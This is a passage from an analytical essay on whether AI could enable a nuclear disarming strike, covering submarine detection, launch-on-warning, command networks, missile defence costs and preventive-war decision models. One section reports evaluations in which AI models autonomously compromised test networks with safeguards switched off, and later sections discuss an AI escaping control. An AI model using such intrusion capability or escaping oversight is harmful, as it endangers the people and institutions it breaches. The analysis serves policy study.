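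An attacker could try to hide what it was building. Pimpale suggests secretly adapting ordinary communications satellites to work as radar, but doubts the secret would last. Stefanick thinks a system that could watch American submarines would be visible well in advance, because it would need many satellites sending out their own signals. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's confidence depends on the defender noticing in time, but the Soviet Union did not notice for years.

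AI could also help a defender hide its forces, which is a further reason to doubt that an attacker could find them. In 2019 Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation and Marjory Blumenthal, whom Stefanick cites, suggested that deception might be AI's "killer app". The kind of system that learns to recognise a submarine's sound can also learn to imitate it. A defender could deploy large numbers of decoy submarines, or use AI to find the disguise most likely to fool an enemy's image-recognition software. Geist later developed the argument in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*.

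Stefanick agrees that AI could help the side that is hiding, but expects an improvement rather than a revolution, since simple recordings already work. Geist's argument rests on a more fundamental point, that no amount of intelligence can distinguish a decoy from a real launcher if both produce the same data. The attacker has to collect different data, such as a closer image or a report from a spy. A defender with much weaker AI may not know which signals the attacker relies on, so its decoys could fail without its knowing. But the attacker needs near-certainty, and it could not be sure that the decoys had failed either.

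On present evidence, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger case on truck-mounted launchers and American submarines. Pimpale's scenario becomes more plausible if one country gains a lead of several years and its rival does not realise what that lead makes possible.

### How the launchers compare with what a strike needs

The table applies the three limits on retaliation to each force separately. It leaves out missile defence and assumes that no silo or garrison launches on warning. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

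| Target | Could an attacker expect no arrivals? | Four or fewer? | Fewer than a hundred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | Only with about five warheads on each | Possibly | Yes |
| Trucks in garrison | Possibly, if none are out | Possibly | Yes |
| Dispersed Chinese trucks | No | No | Probably |
| Dispersed Russian trucks | No | No | Unlikely |
| Chinese submarines | Only if all are in port | Only if all are in port | Yes |
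| Russian submarines at sea | No | No | Unlikely |
| American submarines at sea | No | No | No |

The "probably" judgment for Chinese trucks is based on the CSIS estimate for launchers on high alert. Russia's 198 trucks can carry nearly 800 warheads if every missile has four, so an attacker could miss no more than 24 trucks if it wanted fewer than 100 warheads to survive. China's submarine fleet has fewer than 100 warheads in total, while two surviving American submarines would carry at least 160.

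An attacker also has to succeed against every part of a rival's force on the same day. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each of Russia's three groups of weapons (silos, mobile launchers and submarines), it would have a 73 per cent chance of destroying all three. To be 90 per cent sure overall, it would need about a 97 per cent chance against each group. China would have no mobile ICBMs to find in an attack on the United States, but it would have to find every American submarine at sea. In a surprise attack on China, the United States might have no submarines to find, and its success would depend mainly on destroying silos and garrisons that its planners can already locate.

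## Stopping what survives: command networks and missile defence

An attacker that misses a submarine or a few trucks can still escape retaliation in two ways. The surviving crews may never receive an order to fire, or the attacker may intercept what they fire. Pimpale's scenario depends on both: the attacker slows the victim's response until the silos are gone, then uses a very large missile defence to intercept whatever is left.

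### The minutes before the warheads land

To launch on warning, a government has to complete several steps before the first warheads arrive. Satellites or radars detect the attack, officers pass the evidence to the leaders, the leaders decide what it means and issue an order, crews carry it out, and the missiles leave their silos. If any step takes too long, the missiles will still be in their silos when the warheads arrive.

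An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Infrared satellites can detect its exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars can't detect the missile until it rises above the horizon, and the first American warning radars, in 1961, gave only about 15 minutes' notice. Pimpale estimates that missiles launched from a submarine near the coast could reach a target 3,000 kilometres inland in about ten minutes if they flew on a low, flat path, and a coastal target in under five.

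Lieber and Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to absorb a warning and respond. By that estimate, the leaders could respond in time to ICBMs launched from Montana but not to missiles launched from submarines close to Russia. A flatter trajectory keeps the warhead in the atmosphere longer, which makes it less accurate, and attacks on silos need the most accuracy.

The attacker also has a timing problem. The eight to ten American submarines usually at sea carry between 640 and 1,000 warheads. Aiming three warheads at each of Russia's 126 loaded silos would take 378, but aiming three at each of China's 343 would take 1,029, more than the submarines carry. The rest would have to come on slower weapons, such as ICBMs. If the attacker fired everything at once, the defender would have some 20 minutes after the first explosions to launch missiles from the silos left for the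 ICBMs. If the attacker timed everything to land together, satellites would detect the ICBMs about half an hour before impact.

Governments have been reluctant to rely on launch on warning, because missiles cannot be called back and warnings can be wrong. Around 1980 an officer telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night to say that hundreds of missiles were on their way. A second call cancelled the alarm about a minute before Brzezinski planned to ring the president. In 1983 sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite to give a false warning of missile launches.

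In a 1981 directive, President Reagan said the United States would not rely on launching missiles irrevocably on warning of an attack, though it should be ready to launch its bombers, which can turn back. He also wanted Soviet planners to remain unsure how the United States would respond. In 1997 a White House official said the policy was to wait for actual explosions before launching. Pimpale thinks this is probably still the policy, but his evidence is old, and a president is free to act differently.

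Soviet planners put less weight on launching early, partly because they trusted their silos and mobile missiles to survive. Russia's 2024 policy allows it to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable information that a massive air or missile attack is crossing its border. A Chinese military document likewise permits launching before enemy warheads land. Pimpale still suspects that all three governments would wait for at least one explosion before retaliating fully, but an attacker could not be sure that they would.

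### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

Killing the leaders before they can give an order is called decapitation. Nuclear-armed states have prepared for it by deciding in advance who may act if the leaders cannot.

President Eisenhower gave senior American commanders written authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. The National Security Archive has published the instructions, and versions of them remained in force under President Johnson. Current arrangements are secret, but presidential authority passes to a successor. Officers aboard an aircraft can also launch Minuteman missiles by radio if the control centres on the ground are destroyed.

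Britain relies on "letters of last resort". Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, and the navy locks one in a safe aboard each missile submarine. The commander opens it only after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the British government and that the prime minister and any chosen deputy are dead. The historian Peter Hennessy, who uncovered much of what is public about the letters, reported that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. In the letter, the prime minister can order the commander to retaliate, tell him not to, leave the choice to him, or put the boat under an ally's command. British crews can fire without a code from London, so they can retaliate even if the command network has failed and the prime minister is dead.

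The letters are secret, and some may forbid retaliation. Denis Healey, one of the deputies in the 1960s, later said he would not have ordered it. Even so, an attacker who put the chance of retaliation at 50% would be risking retaliation with about 40 warheads. The letters could also matter in a war that began elsewhere. Pimpale points out that NATO's mutual defence commitment might bring Britain and France into a war after a Chinese attack on the United States, though he doubts anyone can predict whether they would act on it.

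The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s for the same purpose. According to Pimpale, when nobody can reach the leaders, Perimeter passes authority to officers in a bunker, who decide whether to launch. Popular accounts instead describe a machine that would fire the whole arsenal by itself. A retired Soviet general said the designers had considered full automation but thought the risk of accidental war too great. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman wrote that the officers could launch the rockets that broadcast firing orders if leaders had switched the system on in a crisis, contact with them was lost, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

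Under both the British and the Russian arrangements, losing contact with the capital is one of the conditions for retaliation, so an attacker that destroys the capital and cuts its communications helps to meet those conditions. The United States depends more on an order getting through, but its submarines can stay at sea for more than two months. An attacker would have to block every successor and every transmitter for that long.

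Pimpale expects a handover of authority to take longer than 30 minutes. In that time an attacker could destroy silos whose crews were waiting for orders, but the delay would not matter for a submarine that could fire the following week.

### AI and the networks that carry orders

AI has recently become very good at breaking into computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier test network, succeeding in three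 of ten attempts.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a test network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in a row show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the success rate on that network is above about 78 per cent. That rate is more than enough for a criminal, who can try another company after a failure, but a state launching a disarming strike gets only one attempt.

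The best AI models now approach the level OpenAI calls "Critical", at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Before releasing an Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

These results show that AI can find its own route through an unfamiliar and fairly secure network. They are much weaker evidence about nuclear command, parts of which have no connection to outside networks and run on old or unusual equipment that a model may never have encountered. An attacker might first have to get an agent or a tampered component inside. The intrusion would then have to stay hidden until the attack, take effect within a particular few minutes and work on every channel at once. None of the institute's published tests covers those conditions.

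Nuclear command also relies on many systems, which are not completely isolated from other networks. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command and communications, and that a "staggering number" of other military networks feed into them or could. Shanahan, a retired general who worked on the Pentagon's early AI programmes, worries that errors or manipulation in those networks could spread. The connections give an intruder more ways in, but disabling one system achieves little because there are so many. If a submarine could receive its order by five independent routes, and the attacker had a 90 per cent chance of cutting each, the attacker would have a 59 per cent chance of cutting all five. A software flaw shared by several routes would increase that chance.

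An attacker might do better by making leaders doubt what they see. Pimpale thinks that outright hacking of warning systems is unlikely, but that AI could find weaknesses an attacker could use to confuse or delay them. Shanahan describes how an adversary could use fabricated recordings of leaders, or disinformation aimed at the indicators that warning staff watch. Leaders who no longer trusted their sensors would probably wait for an explosion before retaliating, and might lose their silos as a result. The attacker also runs a risk, since false data could wrongly convince the leaders that an attack had begun, and discovering an intrusion could prompt them to send submarines to sea and disperse their missile trucks.

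A large AI lead could plausibly prevent a rival from launching on warning, but the evidence that it could block retaliation by a submarine at sea for weeks is much weaker.

### Ten surviving warheads

Suppose ten warheads survive, their crews fire them all, and each would reach a city if nothing stopped it. The table shows what different defences achieve when each interception succeeds or fails independently of the others.

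| Warheads stopped | Expected arrivals | Chance that none arrives | Chance that four or fewer arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 38% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | almost 100% |

A defence that stops nine warheads in ten would be good enough for a leader who would be deterred only if five got through. For a leader unwilling to lose even one city, it would fail about two times in three. That leader would need a defence that stops 99 per cent, and would still run a one in ten risk of losing a city. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers, similarly says that a defence against nuclear missiles "provides decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect", because even one warhead on a major city could kill a million people.

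Defences with the same average can carry very different risks. A defence might stop every warhead if it can recognise the enemy's decoys, which is 90 per cent likely, and none if it can't. It would also stop 90 per cent on average, but the chance that nothing arrives would be 90 per cent instead of 35, and the chance that all ten warheads arrive would be 10 per cent.

Interfering with command likewise stops either all of a submarine's warheads or none. If all ten warheads are on one submarine, and the attacker has an even chance of keeping it from firing, then adding a defence with a 90 per cent chance of intercepting each warhead raises the chance that none arrive to 67 per cent. Raising that to 90 per cent would take about an 85 per cent chance of keeping the submarine from firing.

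### Forty-four interceptors

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system the United States has deployed to protect its mainland from ICBMs. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which are meant to hit warheads as they coast through space. The Pentagon planned to add 20 new ones from 2028, according to the Arms Control Association's *New ICBM Interceptor to Cost $18 Billion*.

By January 2021 the system had succeeded in 10 of 18 tests, which Isaacs and Hickey (2021), in *Missile Defense Costs Soar Out of This World*, called "highly scripted". The Pentagon reported another success in December 2023. Pimpale uses 55 per cent as the chance that one interceptor hits. In 2017 President Trump said American interceptors worked 97 per cent of the time. Nobody has shown that for a single interceptor, but four fired at one warhead would come close if each had the tested success rate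 and their failures were independent:

1 − (1 − 0.556)^4 ≈ 0.96

Firing four interceptors at each of the ten warheads would use 40 of the 44 and give about a 67 per cent chance of stopping all ten. This is the most favourable reasonable estimate, because the interceptors share a design and identify warheads by the same signs, so whatever causes one to miss may cause all four to miss.

Decoys are the most likely cause. There is no air in space, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. A missile can release dozens of balloons, or put the warhead inside one. If each of the ten warheads came with nine decoys that the defence could not tell from the warhead, 44 interceptors would face 100 objects. Firing one interceptor at each of 44 objects would destroy two or three of the ten warheads on average. Light decoys slow down and drop behind the warheads once they reach the atmosphere,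 but that final phase lasts less than a minute. A defence that waits for it therefore needs interceptors near every city.

The American Physical Society panel assessed how well the United States could stop one North Korean ICBM, or ten fired in quick succession. Even without considering the larger and more advanced Russian and Chinese forces, it concluded that American capability was low and would probably stay low for 15 years. The physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) go further in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, writing that no American system has been shown capable of stopping even one missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. They helped lead the panel, so this is not an independent assessment.

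Lamb and Grego also consider smaller attacks, including "ragged retaliation" by the forces that survive a disarming strike. One Russian submarine could fire 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, and a single missile could carry five to ten. If a US first strike missed even one submarine, the retaliation could overwhelm the 44 US interceptors. China would have even less missile defence to rely on if it were the attacker. The panel says Russian and Chinese missile defences currently have little strategic relevance to the United States.

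### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missiles of every kind, from any country. The programme, since named Golden Dome, now has a narrower first goal. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, said the priority was to stop a small attack meant to kill American leaders, or an attack by a "rogue nation". The first stage, due in 2028, mostly connects existing systems. The second, due in 2035, is supposed to add new technology such as directed-energy weapons.

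The most ambitious part would put interceptors in orbit to hit missiles during their boost phase, the three to five minutes when their engines are burning. This has a large advantage over later interception because the missile is bright and easy to see, and destroying it removes all its warheads and decoys together. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* estimates that an interceptor would have only about 100 to 200 seconds to reach its target, so it would have to start nearby. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, and at any moment nearly all of them would be too far from the missile to reach it in time.

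In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's cost estimator, calculated what a system matching Trump's order would require. Its design had 7,800 orbiting interceptors, enough to engage ten ICBMs at once with two shots at each, or 780 interceptors per missile, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, which quotes the study. Each interceptor would cost $22 million and last about five years, so the United States would need roughly 30,000 to maintain the constellation for two decades.

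The ten-missile limit applies to missiles launched at nearly the same time from the same area, so firing in a salvo is a good way to beat the system. In 1991 a Soviet submarine fired 16 missiles in less than four minutes, about the length of one boost phase. Surviving missiles launched hours apart from scattered locations would be easier to stop, because fresh satellites would have moved overhead. CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm its design with their existing forces, but it was considering a large attack, which they might be unable to mount after suffering a first strike.

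CBO also included three ground sites with 60 interceptors each, according to *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lamb and Grego say a limited strike by a dozen Russian or Chinese missiles would involve 60 warheads. If the 180 interceptors worked as well as those already tested, and three were fired at each warhead, about five warheads would get through.

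The whole design would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, including $743 billion for the space interceptors. Guetlein puts his programme at $185 billion over ten years and says outside estimates misunderstand it. The Pentagon has refused to brief CBO, so nobody can properly compare the figures. The most likely explanation for most of the gap is that Guetlein is planning a much smaller system. He has told Congress that boost-phase interceptors will not go into production if they are unaffordable, according to Defense One (2026). Without the space interceptors, CBO's system would cost $448 billion.

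In August 2026 twelve companies passed the first ground tests for space interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027. The Pentagon still expects a first working capability by summer 2028, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). An attacker in 2026 therefore can't count on the system to stop retaliation. Congress has provided nearly $25 billion for the programme, but Guetlein warned in August that a dispute over how to fund it put the programme at risk. In November Senate budget-writers objected to the Pentagon's funding plan and demanded an independent cost estimate.

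### The price of cancelling one more warhead

A country's missile defence may lead its rival to build more warheads. If stopping an extra warhead costs more than building one, the rival can restore its deterrent for less than the defence cost. Analysts call the comparison between these two costs the cost-exchange ratio.

A ground site with 60 interceptors would cost about $15 billion to build and $410 million a year to run, according to CBO figures reported in ISS Tracker's *Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome*. Over 20 years, that is roughly $390 million per interceptor. The table uses $200 million for the rival's missile, close to the Pentagon's 2024 estimate for Sentinel, its next ICBM, with a share of development and new silos included. This high price favours the defence, although it leaves out the missile's running costs.

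| Added threat | What the defence adds | Cost over 20 years | Ratio to a $200 million missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile with one warhead | 4 ground interceptors | $1.5 billion | 8 to 1 |
| Missile with ten warheads | 40 ground interceptors | $15 billion | 77 to 1 |
| One more missile in a salvo | 780 space interceptors, with replacements | $74 billion | 370 to 1 |

The rival pays even less if it adds a warhead to a missile that has room for one, or a few balloons.

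Pimpale argues that AI could reverse this. His example of interceptors becoming cheaper than missiles assumes that interceptor prices fall a hundredfold, but his article forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would make the two weapons cost the same. In the table, a tenfold fall would give the defence a slight advantage against a single-warhead missile with no decoys, but would leave the other two ratios at about 8 to 1 and 37 to 1.

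Pimpale has a better case on affordability. He envisages about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which at CBO's price would cost $2.2 trillion, plus $440 billion a year for replacements. At a tenth of that price, they would cost $220 billion plus $44 billion a year, which a superpower could afford. At 780 satellites per missile, they could engage about 128 missiles at once, far more than a competent first strike should leave. The attacker only needs to be able to afford a defence against the surviving missiles, even if defending against the whole arsenal would cost more than the arsenal itself.

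Pimpale also expects AI to reduce most of these costs. CBO, which assumed cheaper rockets than today's, found that launches account for less than 5 per cent of the cost of the space layer. But rockets still burn fuel and wear out. If that kept launch costs near 5 per cent of the original total, everything else would have to become almost 20 times cheaper to make the total ten times cheaper. As the discussion of satellites and drones showed, Pimpale's own figures for two launch companies make even a tenfold saving hard to reach.

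The argument also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. A rival a few months behind in AI would soon be building cheaper missiles too, so the ratio would move much less. A lead of several years could change the ratio, but only if the leader kept the rival from buying or copying the AI tools.

The figure of 780 satellites per missile comes mostly from geometry, which cheap engineering does not change. AI could lower it by recognising a launch and firing sooner, which would let each satellite cover more ground. The rival can raise it again by fitting its missiles with motors that burn out faster, or it can attack the satellites and fire through the gap. Even with better AI, the attacker would have to replace 20,000 satellites a year, a much larger task than changing a rocket motor. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, judge that highly effective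 countermeasures to space interceptors are "within easy reach" of Russia and China.

### Weapons that avoid the defences

A surviving warhead can be delivered by a cruise missile instead of a ballistic missile. Cruise missiles fly close to the ground rather than through space, so hills and the curve of the Earth hide them from distant radars. CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* describes ballistic missile defences as ill-suited to stopping them. Defending a whole country against cruise missiles takes a separate network of sensors and interceptors. CBO's version of Golden Dome includes some cruise missile defences, which is one reason it costs so much even without the space layer.

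The American Physical Society panel lists other ways to get around missile defence: short-range missiles fired from ships off the coast, nuclear-armed underwater drones, and warheads that travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit and can arrive from an unexpected direction. A few such weapons can defeat a very good defence. If eight of ten surviving warheads were on ballistic missiles and the defence stopped all eight, but it had only a 50 per cent chance of stopping each of the other two, carried on cruise missiles, the chance that none got through would be 25 per cent.

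Russia has gone furthest in building weapons for this purpose. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo, much larger than an ordinary one, designed to cross an ocean and explode near a coastal city. President Putin announced it in 2018, and in October 2025 he said Russia had tested it running on its reactor. He also announced a long flight by Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. These claims don't show that either weapon is ready for war. Both would also have to survive the first strike, and an attacker could destroy the submarine that carries Poseidon while it is in port.

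If the carrier were at sea, interceptors in Alaska or in orbit could not stop the Poseidon torpedo. But at 100 kilometres an hour, Poseidon would take about four days to travel 10,000 kilometres. In that time the attacker could search for it, evacuate the threatened ports or demand that Russia's surviving commanders recall it, if they can.

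## When attacking a nuclear-armed AI rival could look rational

A leader deciding whether to launch a disarming strike would have to judge what it would prevent, even if they knew exactly how many warheads would survive it. A state that fears a rival's AI would have to weigh nuclear retaliation within hours or days against a loss of independence that might come in a few years or never.

### The decision rule

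The comparison needs four quantities:

- D is the loss if the rival retaliates.
- p is the chance of escaping retaliation. (In the discussion of Bundy's argument, p was the chance of suffering it.)
- C is the cost of attacking even if the attack works. It includes lost trade, the reaction of allies, smoke from the attacker's own warheads, and having fewer weapons left to deter a third nuclear power.
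- B is the expected loss from the rival's AI that attacking would avert, compared with the best alternative to attacking.

Attacking pays only if

C + (1 − p) × D < B

so the highest chance of retaliation a leader could accept is (B − C)/D.

Suppose C is 5 per cent of D. If B is 20 per cent of D, the leader could accept up to a 15 per cent chance of retaliation. If B is only 2.5 per cent of D, the attack would do more harm than it prevented even if no retaliatory warhead landed, so no improvement in targeting or missile defence could make it worthwhile.

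The same threat can produce either value of B, depending on the alternatives to a strike. Suppose a leader thinks that domination by the rival would be exactly as bad as retaliation, and that the chance of it is 30 per cent if he does nothing. A strike would cut the chance to 10 per cent, so B is 20 per cent of D. If his intelligence chief then offers a sabotage campaign that would cut it to 12.5 per cent with almost no downside, the strike gains only another 2.5 percentage points. B falls to 2.5 per cent of D, and the strike no longer looks rational.

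At the other extreme, if B is greater than C + D, the leader gains by attacking even when retaliation is certain. This is most likely when the leader expects only a few warheads to arrive. Suppose D is the loss of five city centres, C is just as large, and the leader thinks permanent subjugation would be ten times as bad as D. A strike that cut the chance of subjugation by more than 20 percentage points would then be worth losing five cities to him. Bundy's argument holds against such a leader only if B is never that large, or if he refuses to sacrifice cities for any benefit.

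### When the number of cities matters

Using a single value for D means counting one arriving warhead as the same loss as a hundred. Suppose two leaders agree that a hundred arriving warheads would be a loss of 100 units but disagree about smaller numbers. One counts each warhead as one unit. The other sees the first destroyed city as half the disaster, and so counts the first warhead as 50 units and each later one as about half a unit.

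The table applies both views to the earlier example of 300 single-warhead launchers, with independent misses and no missile defence. B is 20 units and C is 5, so either leader would attack if the expected loss from retaliation were below 15.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average arrivals | Chance of at least one | Expected loss, proportional leader | Expected loss, first-city leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
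| 90% | 30 | almost 100% | 30 | 65 |
| 95% | 15 | almost 100% | 15 | 57 |
| 99% | 3 | 95% | 3 | 49 |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 26% | 0.3 | 13 |
| 99.965% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 | 5 |

The proportional leader would attack once the strike would miss fewer than one launcher in 20, while the first-city leader would wait until it would miss fewer than about one in 840. The first-city leader therefore requires a miss rate about 40 times lower, even though both leaders face the same enemy with the same weapons and agree about the danger from the rival's AI.

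A common-cause failure can worry the proportional leader more. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the whole attack fails and all 300 warheads arrive, that leader's expected loss rises by 15 units, which uses up the entire margin even if the strike is otherwise perfect. The first-city leader's expected loss rises by only about 10, because he treats losing the first city as half the disaster. The contrast would be smaller in practice, since additional warheads do less damage once the large cities have been hit. Still, a leader who could accept losing a few cities has good reason to consider what would happen if the plan failed completely.

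### The "suicide region" and the missing second strike

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race to AGI lacks the restraint that retaliation provides in a nuclear standoff. Tan, a finance scholar, starts with a simple model of a nuclear first strike. If V is the prize for success, and the other letters keep their meanings, striking pays when

V > (C + (1 − p) × D) / p

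Tan's rule is close to the one above, except that the attacker gets the prize, B, only if it escapes retaliation. The rule above counts B either way, because a strike that leaves five warheads may still have wrecked the rival's AI programme. The two rules give similar thresholds when the attacker is very likely to escape retaliation. If C is 5 per cent of D and the chance of escape is 85 per cent, B has to exceed 20 per cent of D under the rule above and 24 per cent under Tan's. If the chance of escape is 50 per cent, B has to exceed 55 per cent of D under the rule above and 110 per cent under Tan's.

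In both versions, a larger D makes a strike harder to justify. Tan finds that this does not hold in a race to deploy AGI. In that model, the disaster is an AI that escapes control and ruins everyone, whichever country built it. A country that holds back while its rival deploys would suffer the same ruin, so the ruin does not affect the comparison between leading and following.

For example, suppose the AI has an even chance of being safe, costs 1 to build and would cause a loss of 10 to each country if it were unsafe. Deploying first is better than letting the rival deploy first if the prize is worth more than 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 12. If the loss were 100, the second threshold would rise to 102 and the first would stay at 2. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where each country deploys an AI at an expected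 loss because it thinks its rival otherwise would.

The algebra is right, but the contrast with nuclear deterrence depends on what Tan assumes happens to a country that waits. In the nuclear model the country survives, because its rival is not about to strike, while in the AI model the rival deploys AGI. If the AI rival would hold back too, the threshold for deploying AGI would have the same formula as the nuclear one, and a larger disaster would again be a stronger reason for restraint. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, using an earlier model, found stable cooperation possible before a race begins. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that adding shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

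Tan also assumes that the country in second place gets almost nothing, because the winner dominates it in every domain, including the military one. But it is disputed whether AGI could dominate a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the second-place country could keep a quarter of the prize, the threshold for deploying first would double, and if it could keep half, the incentive to be first would disappear.

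Nuclear retaliation also differs from a runaway AI because it can harm one country alone. Tan shows that a penalty imposed only on the country that deploys would restore some restraint. A nuclear threat could similarly discourage conquest, but hardly deployment, because few people would believe a threat to destroy cities over the release of a computer program. Tan's model therefore helps explain why countries might race recklessly, but it gives no reason to think a second-strike force would stop deterring a nuclear attack during the race.

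### Why a leader might think the stakes are enormous

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), is the fullest study of whether AGI could cause a preventive war. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the four variables that Burdette and Demelash consider most important: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well preventive action would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Inevitability and the size of the shift mainly affect B. A leader who expects a conflict anyway has less to lose by starting it.

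Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country to get AGI to keep its lead. Leaders might then gamble on an attack if they also believed they could avoid a general war.

The most important belief behind such an attack would be that losing the AI race is permanent. A country can hope to recover a lost province, but it could not recover from a rival's "decisive strategic advantage". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) takes this term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it as an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. A small lead might grow into such an advantage if AI took over AI research, because each improvement would speed up the next.

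Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this fear in their 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy". They argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A later reply to critics, published in AI Frontiers, argued that the race gives states reasons to fight whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy.

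Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into steps, taking China as the country that is behind. He estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. By disempowerment he means that the Communist Party would fall or that China would cease to be a great power. These are very different losses for the country, but a leader who expected to lose power, and perhaps his life, might find them equally bad. If such a leader thought a strike would cut the chance of disempowerment from 90 per cent to 10, and that retaliation would be no worse for him than disempowerment, he could accept a 75 per cent chance of retaliation (with C still at 5 per cent of D).

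American promises would not reassure Beijing much, because a country with a decisive advantage could break any promise without being punished. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a version without that rule. But he doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit, and Beijing would have to trust that it had.

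A leader might also fear that the rival would lose control of its AI. Tan shows that this fear can increase the pressure to act. If a government thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60 per cent, being first seems to cut the risk of a shared disaster by 20 percentage points. The worse it thinks the disaster would be, the more it wants to be first. The same belief could increase B for a leader considering an attack, even if that leader did not expect the rival to use its AI for conquest.

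### Why B may be smaller than it looks

A country would lose its independence to a rival's AI only if several things went wrong. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival gains a long lead, an even chance that such a lead proves decisive, and an even chance that the rival then uses it for domination. The chance of domination is then 12.5 per cent. If a strike would remove four-fifths of that danger, and domination is as bad as retaliation, B is 10 per cent of D and the tolerable chance of retaliation is 5 per cent. Each of these probabilities is a guess, whereas leaders know how much damage a nuclear weapon does to a city.

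In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders take even a small chance of nuclear catastrophe seriously, which makes up for doubts about whether the victim would carry out its threat to retaliate. But he also cites Japan in 1941 as a country that started a disastrous war out of desperation, and thinks China's leaders might feel similarly if they expected to lose the AI race decisively. Japan is an imperfect parallel because its leaders did not face an enemy that could destroy their cities within the hour.

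The most important reply is that a working nuclear deterrent limits what the winner of the race could do. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon notes that North Korea's economy is minuscule beside those of the United States, China or South Korea, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. He argues that nuclear weapons changed great-power conflict from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction, where each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. AGI would make a country much stronger, but a weaker country that cares more about its own survival could still outbid it.

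Goldstein and Salib reach a similar conclusion about an America that lost the race. If its deterrent held, it could still defend its own territory, but it would lose much of its power to police the rest of the world. That would be a serious loss, especially for allies that relied on American protection, but a much smaller one than losing independence. A leader who saw the difference would assign B a much lower value.

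This reply depends on the deterrent surviving, so it is weakest for a country that fears its rival's AI will find its submarines and stop its missiles. But that country would have reason to strengthen its deterrent before it had reason to attack. Goldstein and Salib list extreme measures such as giving more officers the authority to launch, or building systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. They also suggest that a weak state could threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. That threat is weaker than it sounds, because a remote stockpile would have far less around it to burn than a city does. All these measures raise the risk of an accidental war, but a government could adopt them without killing anyone.

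A decisive lead may also not arrive all at once. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and to advance faster in some fields than in others. If so, a country would rarely face a single moment when it had to attack or lose for good. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from a Washington defence think tank, adds that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and weapons, which could be slow or too expensive. These are good reasons to doubt a sudden reversal of military power, but weaker reasons to expect slow progress in AI itself, which has already moved faster than the timetable in Pimpale's scenario.

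### Cheaper ways to stop or catch a rival

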